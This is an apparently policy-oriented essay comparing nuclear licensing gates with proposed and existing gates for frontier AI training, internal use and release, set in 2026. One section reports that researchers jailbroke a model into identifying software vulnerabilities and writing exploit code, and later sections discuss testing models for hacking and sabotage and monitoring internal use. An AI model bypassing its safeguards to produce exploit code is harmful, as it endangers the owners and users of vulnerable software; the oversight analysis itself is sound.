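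Under the rule that the Supreme Court described, an American regulator deciding whether a plant is safe enough to license may not consider the investment at all, so a plant that fails the standard must stay shut even if running it would be good value. This makes the threat of refusal at the final stage more credible to a company deciding how carefully to build. British law gives regulators more scope to consider the cost of altering a finished plant, which is one reason ONR wants to influence the design before construction.

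### Taking pressure off the last gate

An earlier approval stage helps with problems that are already visible, like the roads around Seabrook. It would not have revealed Byron's poorly qualified inspectors, and nobody approving Bataan in the 1970s could have taken account of Chernobyl. Some decisions have to come late, so it matters who makes them and who pays if permission is refused.

Two studies suggest that officials who approved a plant's construction should not be the only ones deciding whether it may operate. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students divided research money between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier chosen a part that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) found a similar pattern in nine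 years of data on 132 California banks, which recognised more bad loans after senior managers had left. The bank evidence is weaker because the same losses could have driven the managers out.

A new decision-maker may also bear too little of the cost of refusing. North Rhine-Westphalia could delay Kalkar while the federal government and others paid most of the cost. Compensation can correct this when a government stops a plant for political reasons. In 2021, for example, Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over its accelerated nuclear phase-out.

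The same rule would be harmful if applied to refusals on safety grounds. If a government must pay $5 billion whenever its regulator refuses a finished plant, the money already spent on construction becomes a cost of refusing. The builder would also have less reason to build carefully. It seems better for owners to bear the loss when a plant fails a standard they knew about, and for the public to share it when the government changes its mind. Shoreham's costs were divided somewhat like this. State regulators blamed poor management for $1.4 billion of the costs and made shareholders absorb that amount, leaving customers to pay the other $4.2 billion.

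Staged finance, in which investors release money only as a project passes each gate, limits the loss from an early refusal. It protects investors less against a refusal at the end, because the plant must be built and paid for before anyone can test it. A regulator can still keep that loss from growing by delaying steps that are expensive to reverse, such as starting a nuclear reactor's chain reaction, until the owner has every other permission it needs.

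Delaying testing also costs money. Suppose that low-power testing at Shoreham could have brought its opening forward by three months, saving $50 million a month, but would have added $300 million to the cost of abandoning the plant. Early testing would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of abandonment was below one in three. LILCO's managers went ahead because they thought the NRC would probably grant a full licence. They were right about that, but they should have asked how likely the plant was to open.

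## Measuring whether permission gates cause delay and cost

Governments and regulators rarely refuse a finished plant, but permission gates add some time or expense for every plant that passes through them. Reformers in Britain and the United States argue that regulation has made nuclear power stations too slow and too expensive to build. People often use "regulatory delay" to cover three different things. Waiting is the time a plant stands ready for its next step without permission to take it. Preparation is the time and money a company spends getting ready for a gate. Redesign covers the changes and repeated work that regulation requires.

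| Cost | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Dates of the last submission, the permission and the next step | The plant may not have been ready to move |
| Preparation | Staff hours, fees and the cost of tests | A careful company would have done some of the work anyway |
| Redesign | A record of each change and the reason for it | The change may come from a safety standard that would apply without any gate |

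### Five days and eight days at Vogtle

Waiting time is the easiest of these to measure. NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* shows that the regulator received Southern Nuclear's last notice, confirming that the reactor had met all its ITAAC, on 29 July 2022. The NRC made the finding that allowed fuel loading five days later, on 3 August, and it took effect immediately (Federal Register, 2022). For Unit 4, the company finished its submissions on 20 July 2023, and NRC (2023) announced permission to load fuel eight days later.

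Even those few days may not have delayed fuel loading. World Nuclear News' *First new Vogtle unit closing in on October fuel load* shows that the company was planning to load Unit 3's fuel in October before it had sent the last notices. It began loading about ten weeks after the finding. At Unit 4 the gap was about three weeks, according to Georgia Power's *Milestone is pivotal prior to startup testing and commercial operation* (2023). Even if Unit 3 had been ready to load fuel, the wait would have cost little compared with the project as a whole. Interest at 5 percent on a $17 billion reactor is about $2.3 million a day, or $12 million for five days.

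The final wait was short because NRC staff had been reviewing the company's notices throughout construction. They also agreed to review its plans for unfinished ITAAC, which the rules did not require, so disagreements about what a criterion meant came up early. The five days do not include the hours that either side spent on this work.

The five days also exclude earlier waits. The dispute over Unit 3's reinforcing bars delayed its first nuclear concrete by about six months. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2012 the owners and builders were in an $800 million dispute over delays in getting regulatory approvals. That figure is a claim in a contract dispute rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a project with almost no wait for its regulator at the end can still have had a long one at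 the start.

The cost of preparing an application is harder to measure. NuScale, an American reactor developer, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on an application to certify its design. Much of that money paid for engineering it would have needed to build any reactor. To find the cost of the permission gate alone, an analyst would have to estimate what NuScale would have spent to satisfy only its own engineers, lenders and insurers, then subtract that from the total.

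### The American building wave

Most research on redesign concerns the reactors that American utilities built in the 1970s and 1980s. The time needed to plan, license and build one rose from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11 within a decade, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979). For the RAND Corporation, Mooz (1978) ran regressions on the permit times, construction times and capital costs of 39 plants. He found that, after adjusting for inflation, costs rose by about $140 per kilowatt each year, or $140 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt plant.

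A yearly trend can't show why costs rose, because reactors were getting bigger, safety rules were multiplying and site labour was becoming less productive in the same years. American law had required a construction permit and an operating licence since the 1950s, so having two gates can't by itself explain why costs rose sharply in the 1970s, though regulators may have demanded more at each one.

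The regulator's own doubts about reactor safety seem to have delayed licensing more than the public did, although many people blamed public hearings. Cohen (1979) examined that claim using plants licensed between 1967 and 1978. In federal surveys from this period, utilities blamed equipment suppliers and labour problems about three times as often as they blamed regulation, but these counts don't measure how long each problem lasted.

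The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to many new requirements, some of which applied to reactors already under construction. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* calls such mid-construction changes the best-documented cause of rising American costs. They are expensive because the builder may have to tear out finished work. But costs were already rising. According to the Cato Institute, construction costs rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors that utilities started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

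Management also mattered. Forsyth and colleagues cite a government analysis of 67 reactors, which found that construction cost 35 percent less when the utility managed it instead of hiring an outside firm. The utilities that did so may have been more capable, but that would still suggest that management, rather than gates, made the difference. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction at the time of the accident and took only six years to build, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. It went through the same two licences as plants that took twice as long.

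### Costs in seven countries

The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, summarised a study by two of its researchers and a colleague. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors built worldwide. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

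In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every country. The exception was South Korea, whose figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They also argued that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs. They complained that nobody could check the data, which the Breakthrough Institute now offers for download on its page.

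Their most important objection for measuring delay was that the study used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if the builder finished it in one night and paid no interest. Suppose a company spends *C* at a steady rate over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*. By the time the plant opens, it has cost:

C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 7 percent interest, a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion costs $6.2 billion if construction takes 6 years and $7.8 billion if it takes 12. A comparison of overnight costs would leave out the $1.6 billion that the delay added.

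Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that financing costs vary so much between countries and periods that including them would hide the trend in construction costs. That is a fair defence of their method for studying construction, but it doesn't help measure the cost of delay. A researcher could avoid this variation by applying the same interest rate to every reactor's actual building time.

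The international comparison can't isolate the effect of gates. South Korea licenses nuclear construction and operation separately, but it also has a single utility that has built similar reactors one after another. In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) found evidence that this kind of repetition helps. They compared French and American reactors using linked equations for cost and building time, since each can affect the other. Experience reduced costs only when the same engineering firm built the same model again, and standardisation reduced them further by shortening construction.

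### Dividing up the blame

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Building the same design again did not lower costs, and in three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

They then broke one standard plant's costs into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision, made up 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation probably caused some of this by requiring more analysis and paperwork, but late drawings and poor planning probably did too. Interviews with workers at the time suggested they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

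The study's best-known figure on regulation is that safety staff interfering with work on site caused about 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017. That direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The estimate also depends on the researchers' judgment of how much of each slowdown to attribute to safety checks. It mostly reflects inspection and quality control during the work, which could continue even if a regulator abolished every hold point.

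Forsyth and colleagues tried to divide the blame for a whole plant. They compared two model American reactors of the same size, both entering service in 1987. One represented the best-run projects and the other a typical project:

| | Well-run plant | Typical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost, 1987 dollars | $1.46 billion | $2.53 billion |
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months |

Including interest, the typical plant cost $1.31 billion more. In the model, design and management account for 40.6 percent of that increase, construction subcontractors for 26.1 percent, the regulator for 22.2 percent and equipment suppliers for 11.2 percent. The regulator's share of the 26-month delay is 13 percent.

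These shares depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The researchers assumed that the regulator caused all the rework from starting construction with an unfinished design. This accounts for about 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points, yet many companies choose to start early. When the researchers assumed somewhat less skilled subcontractors, the subcontractors' share rose from 26 to 38 percent.

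The comparison also can't show what gates cost in total. Both model plants went through the same American licensing process, so anything it cost them equally is already included in the cost of the well-run plant. The result instead suggests that a company can save a great deal of money without any change in its permissions.

### One licence and several in recent projects

Four recent projects allow a rough comparison of licensing systems. Vogtle and V.C. Summer, an abandoned project in South Carolina, used combined licences. Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 needed separate permissions to build, load fuel and raise power.

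| Project | Early estimate | Outcome | First reactor due | Joined the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $14 billion | About $35 billion | 2016 | 2023 |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 | $9.8 billion | Abandoned in 2017 after $9 billion | 2016 | Never |
| Olkiluoto 3 | €3 billion | About €11 billion | 2009 | 2022 |
| Flamanville 3 | €3.3 billion | About €13 billion in 2015 prices | 2012 | 2024 |

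The figures differ in how they account for interest and inflation, so only large gaps between them are informative. The two European reactors ran further over budget than Vogtle, but this is weak evidence that Vogtle's combined licence helped, because V.C. Summer had the same kind of licence and the same reactor design, and its owners abandoned the project.

The European projects also used a different design, the EPR, and were the first two of their kind. Staged permission did not prevent faster construction in China, which built two EPRs at Taishan under its own system of separate permissions for construction and fuel loading. The first joined the grid less than nine years after builders poured the first concrete, compared with about 17 years at each European plant. Taishan's builders had lessons from Europe and the support of an industry that was already building many reactors.

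The start-up permissions can explain only a small part of the European delays. Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 each took about a year and a half to go from fuel loading to full power, and repairs took up much of that time. Even if the permissions had caused that whole year and a half, more than ten years of delay would remain at each plant.

Approvals during construction are harder to judge because a late approval can result from a slow regulator or from a company that submits poor drawings, and the approval date doesn't show which. Olkiluoto's builders blamed slow document approvals for some of their delays, while TVO blamed the builders. Arbitrators largely sided with TVO in interim rulings, and in 2018 the builders agreed to pay it €450 million.

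### The British reform case

Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued in its November 2025 report that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because several regulators have overlapping roles and demand costly measures against very small risks. Its 47 recommendations included a single commission to lead decisions and clearer guidance on when a further safety measure costs too much. The government accepted them in principle within days and set a two-year target for carrying them out. The plans that ONR and the Environment Agency sent to ministers in September 2026 are part of that work.

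The Taskforce's case is strongest on preparation and redesign. A company that has to satisfy several regulators about the same pipe will prepare several sets of evidence, and a single lead decision-maker should reduce this duplication without making the pipe less safe. EDF says British rules required 7,000 changes to the EPR design for Hinkley Point C, which added 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. EDF has an interest in blaming the rules for its overruns, and the number of changes isn't a measure of their cost. But if the figures are roughly right, the standards cost far more than any wait for ONR's consents.

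Removing hold points would not have avoided those changes, because the standards would still have applied, and it might have made them more expensive, because EDF could have poured more concrete before learning that a wall had to move. Britain could relax a standard while keeping every gate. The Taskforce's best-known example, around £700 million of measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, concerns environmental rules and has little to do with ONR's hold points.

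### Deadlines in the United States

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether a new reactor can be built and operated, and at most 12 months to decide whether an existing one can keep running. To enforce these deadlines, it calls for caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover from applicants. According to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order suggested that the existing fees and long reviews served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development."

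There are good arguments for a deadline. A company can hire workers and borrow money more cheaply if it knows when the regulator will decide, and a regulator that charges by the hour has little financial reason to hurry. Some reviews are also similar enough to earlier ones that they should take less time.

The historical evidence is less convincing. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) notes that the NRC approved only eight of 20 applications under its 1989 rules. But most of the approved projects were never finished, largely because of cost. Faster licensing would have helped them only if licensing had been a large part of that cost.

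The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. By May 2026 the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would be late. The main proposal on reactor licensing was still unfinished when the deadline passed on 23 November.

### The critics

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) call the new deadlines arbitrary. The 18-month limit applies to any type of reactor, whether or not its design has a safety record. They link the hurry to AI companies' demand for electricity, and argue that the public would bear extra radiation risk without a clear benefit.

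Their objection to the deadlines is persuasive for new designs. If a reviewer finds an unexplained result in month 17, a fixed deadline forces the NRC to either refuse a design that may be sound or approve one that may not be. It could legally refuse, but it is under political pressure to approve. Pausing the deadline while the company answers a serious question would avoid much of this problem, though the NRC could then ask questions just to get more time.

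Guerra and Khlaaf also worry about the NRC's independence. A separate order in February 2025 gave the White House more control over independent agencies, and Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to consult the defence and energy departments on radiation limits. It also told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries a proportional risk. The critics say that the main international scientific bodies still support that assumption and that the order offered no tested replacement. This dispute is about how safe a plant must be, and the NRC could meet its deadlines without changing the standard.

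They also object to companies using AI to write licensing documents. Writing a safety case forces engineers to work out why their plant is safe, and they may learn less if a machine produces the argument. This could matter even if the document contains no errors, because the same engineers may later have to run the plant.

### Review times in 2026

The NRC got faster. It finished the Robinson licence renewal in less than 12 months, which NRC (2026) called its fastest renewal review, and also met the 12-month limit for Hatch. The Clinch River construction permit took 14 months. TerraPower waited just under two years for its Kemmerer permit, but it had applied more than a year before the order.

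These times leave out some of the work done before the formal review. The count for Clinch River began when the NRC started its formal review, but TVA had by then held an early site permit for more than five years. A regulator can shorten its official reviews by asking for more before it accepts an application, but companies then spend more time preparing, and the plant may not be built any sooner. A better measure would run from the company's first substantial submission to the day it could start work.

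The NRC also saved time on some renewals by doing a shorter environmental assessment. According to Power Magazine, Nieh acknowledged that this removes the public meeting and the chance to comment on a draft. The public would instead have to contest the application early in the process. Some of the time saved therefore came from giving people fewer chances to object rather than from doing the same review more efficiently.

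### Finding out whether safety suffered

Accidents are too rare to reveal the effect of faster reviews within a useful time. If each of the 94 American reactors had a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of serious core damage, the expected number of such accidents in a decade would be 0.047, and the chance of none would be 95 percent. If faster reviews doubled the risk at every reactor, the chance of a decade without one would still be 91 percent. The reactors that received construction permits in 2026 will not provide even this much evidence for years, because none of them is running.

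Near misses are more common than accidents and therefore more informative. The NRC already analyses events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage. It could compare these events at plants that had fast reviews and at similar plants that had slower ones. It could also count how often inspectors later found a fault that was visible in the original application. Those counts should be per hour of inspection, because a regulator that inspects less will find fewer faults even if plants are getting worse.

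The NRC could learn sooner by having a second team review a random sample of the applications it approved quickly. The second team would have no deadline and would not know what the first team had concluded. If it found serious problems that the first team had missed, the NRC would know how the deadline had weakened its reviews while there was still time to correct the plants.

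## The permission gates AI developers face now

An AI developer faces far fewer gates than a company that builds a reactor. In early December 2026, no American or European law required a developer to get an official's consent before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Most of the rules required developers to notify an authority or publish a document. Even without a licensing law, the US government had withdrawn two models and delayed a third that June.

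| Rule | When it applies | Strength of gate on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order of June 2026 | Before release to outside partners | None, because taking part is voluntary |
| US export controls | At any time, including after release | Proceed unless the government objects |
| State laws | By the time of release | Notify and proceed |
| EU AI Act | During training and at release | Notify and proceed, though officials can restrict the model later |
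| Companies' own frameworks | Before release and some internal use | Consent, but from the company itself |

### The federal order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

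The 30 days come before the model goes to those partners, and the order doesn't limit how long they may then have it before the public does. The order also has no procedure for refusing a model, and it expressly doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. On paper this is weaker than any of the four gates, since a developer that doesn't take part doesn't have to notify anyone.

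The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin. Lawfare reported that the cancellation followed calls from David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto czar, and other technology leaders who opposed the order. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Another was that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The version Trump signed 12 days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

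### Two models withdrawn after release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

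The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders had little evidence to weigh against the company's account.

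Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

An American pipeline operator that has heard nothing by day 91 may go ahead, but Anthropic had no such deadline to wait for. The government objected on the third day after release and could have done so at any later time. Anthropic then needed positive consent to resume, much as the operator of a British reactor does after ONR orders a shutdown.

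### GPT-5.6 held back before release

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

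The limited preview began on 26 June, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In its launch announcement, OpenAI had objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had seen Anthropic lose two products two weeks earlier, so it treated a request as if it were a consent requirement. Like the owner of Davis-Besse, it agreed to a restriction that the government might otherwise have imposed.

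### Licensing in practice

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together create a licensing regime, though none does so alone. In its view, the government now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public can use it. The Center often criticizes the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, also concludes that the order has in practice set up an involuntary system of preapproval.

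The White House rejects that description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that an official told CNBC the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. In the same report, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. Government records listed in a lawsuit fit their account. They include 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners cleared for access to a model before its release. The official's statement could still be literally true, because clearing early customers isn't the same as approving a public launch.

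A mandatory permit would need a basis in statute, and Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block one without it. The voluntary form avoids that problem for the government, but it leaves a developer that has agreed to wait with no refusal to challenge, whereas a company that ONR refuses a nuclear licence can ask for a review or go to court.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials had acted after release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. This criticism of the action against Anthropic is fair, though the framework that might have supplied a process was not yet finished. Later actions would be a better test, but officials have disclosed very little about them.

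### What remains undisclosed

Fortune (2026) reported that the administration completed the framework around the start of August and did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, which their developers don't release for others to download and run. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The order classified the cyber test and the threshold for coverage, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that it did not classify the framework itself.

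Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

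Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework and a draft order that it identified as the record covering its legal authority. The government cited national security and argued that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

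The public therefore doesn't know the threshold, the partners, or what a developer can do if it disagrees with a decision. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release.

It makes sense to keep a cyber test secret, because a developer could train a model to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to the time limit for a review or the grounds for objecting. ONR publishes its reasons for major decisions at nuclear sites, even though some information about those sites must also be kept secret.

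### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but no state official can stop the release.

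New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the Act close to California's law. Even that ban would not have been a permission gate, because the developer would have judged its own model and the state could have acted only after the release.

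Illinois's SB 315 appears to follow the same pattern. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan's (2026) close reading of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the proposal treats the three states' measures as a consensus with common requirements. Those requirements centre on assessing risks and disclosing the results, and do not include waiting for official approval.

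### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to pause the run.

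A compute threshold is useful because a company can measure compute and predict it before training. Tech Policy Press warns that the threshold only screens for risk. Developers can structure their training to stay below it, better algorithms achieve more with less compute, and further training can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

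Before a model goes on the EU market, its developer must have technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also have information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must test it and reduce the risks. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to send the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by its release. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer doesn't need the AI Office to accept it.

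Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict or withdraw a model resembles the British regulator's power to prohibit operation of a chemical site. However, the chemical site's operator must first wait for the regulator's conclusions before starting, and an AI developer has no such duty.

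### The companies' own gates

Developers set the strictest pre-release gates for themselves. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a "High" level of capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the company's leaders make the decision.

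A committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release, and the company confirmed this power in an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company but not on the company's own board. He is therefore more independent than a manager, but still part of the organisation.

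Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches certain capability levels, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic held an early version of its Mythos Preview model for a 24-hour review before staff began using it widely. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready.

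Outside testers can advise a company but can't block a model's release. Under California's law, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. But it can change that framework without a regulator's approval if it publishes the change and its reasons, whereas a British nuclear licensee needs ONR's agreement to change arrangements it has approved.

### Rival proposals for a federal gate

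OpenAI's June proposal would require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, evaluate a model before its release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without its conclusions. The nearest equivalent is the British chemical rule, which has no such deadline and comes with a power to prohibit operation.

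Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed gate would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with submissions. Suppose that CAISI can evaluate one model at a time, takes 30 days over each and has a 45-day deadline. If three companies submit models in the same week, it will finish one in time, and the other two can go on sale without an evaluation. Khan also warns that the proposal would override state laws, perhaps before federal tests existed to replace them.

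Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. This would give the government at least a power to object, and it would be a consent requirement if developers had to wait for a pass before deploying. Two days later, the government took Fable 5 away. Anthropic responded that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

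The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a narrower power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A developer could proceed unless the government objected, and the government would have to defend its objection.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A gate at release would miss this step, because a company can use a model for its own research without selling it. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, the wait would keep each one out of its research for a third to a half of the time before the next arrived. The wait alone would only delay the company, but Amodei would combine it with outside testing and a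 government power to block risky training, which would make it closer to the pipeline rule.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California law it had supported spared companies with revenue below $500 million. OpenAI similarly assures readers in its proposal that its rules would not lock in today's industry structure. Khan finds that assurance unsupported because the proposal doesn't settle the threshold or who would pay for the audits and evaluations.

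The charge is weakest against the 60 to 90 day wait, which would mostly slow the leading companies and give others time to catch up. It is stronger against the testing regimes, because the government doesn't yet have agreed ways to measure some of the main risks, and under OpenAI's proposal CAISI would develop those methods with the companies it was measuring.

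## Designing gates for AI training, internal use and release

A developer of frontier AI models could follow the steps in ONR's procedure for a hold point, although some would work much less well than they do at a nuclear power station.

Suppose a country has created an AI regulator, and a company plans to train a model using 10²⁷ computing operations. Months beforehand, the company sends the regulator a schedule of gates that names the manager responsible for each. They then agree on criteria that anyone can check, such as "outside testers have had the finished model for 30 days and have reported". When the evidence is ready, a team inside the company with no stake in the launch reviews it. The company then applies for permission to pass the gate, and the regulator examines a sample of the evidence, runs some of its own tests and publishes the reasons for its decision.

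The company might go through this process at up to seven points. One concerns the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

| Gate | Nearest industrial gate | Evidence due | Who could release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | First nuclear concrete | Data centre security, forecast of capabilities, testing plan | Regulator |
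| At set amounts of compute | Power plateaus at a new reactor | Tests of a saved copy, compared with the forecast | Company reviewers, with the regulator at a few points |
| Before internal use | Fuel loading | Tests for hacking and sabotage, limits on access, working monitoring | A regulatory official with delegated authority |
| Before public release | Acceptance of an offshore safety case | Safety case, results of outsiders' attacks on the safeguards | Regulator |
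| Before publishing the weights | First criticality | Tests after experts have tried to strip out the safeguards | Regulator's board |
| After a major update | Modification of a running plant | Comparison with the last version the regulator reviewed | Company for minor changes, regulator for others |
| Before a withdrawn model returns | Restart after an ordered shutdown | Cause of the fault, tested correction, search for similar faults | The authority that ordered the withdrawal |

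### Gates before release

A gate before training, like the gate before first concrete, can stop a company from making an expensive mistake that it would later be reluctant to undo. An engineer can calculate from drawings how a reactor should behave, but nobody can do the same for an untrained model, so the regulator would mostly be checking the company's preparations. Those checks are still worthwhile for security, because thieves could copy the model before its release. Smith (2024) warned in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that rules covering only deployment would miss this risk.

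During training, performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute, so it makes sense to space the gates by doublings. In a run of 10²⁷ operations, they might come at 1.25, 2.5 and 5 × 10²⁶, with the last one halfway through the run. The company could test a saved copy while training continued and return to an earlier copy if the results were alarming, which is much easier than removing concrete from a reactor building. But developers usually train a model further before turning it into a product, and this can add abilities that the halfway tests didn't find.

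Internal use is harder to control because it has no clear beginning. Inspectors can watch a crane lower fuel into a reactor, but internal use of a model can begin as soon as a researcher tries out a half-trained version. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in existing and proposed rules. The rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal systems, they check compliance at one moment although those systems keep changing, and regulators can see little of what a company does with its own models.

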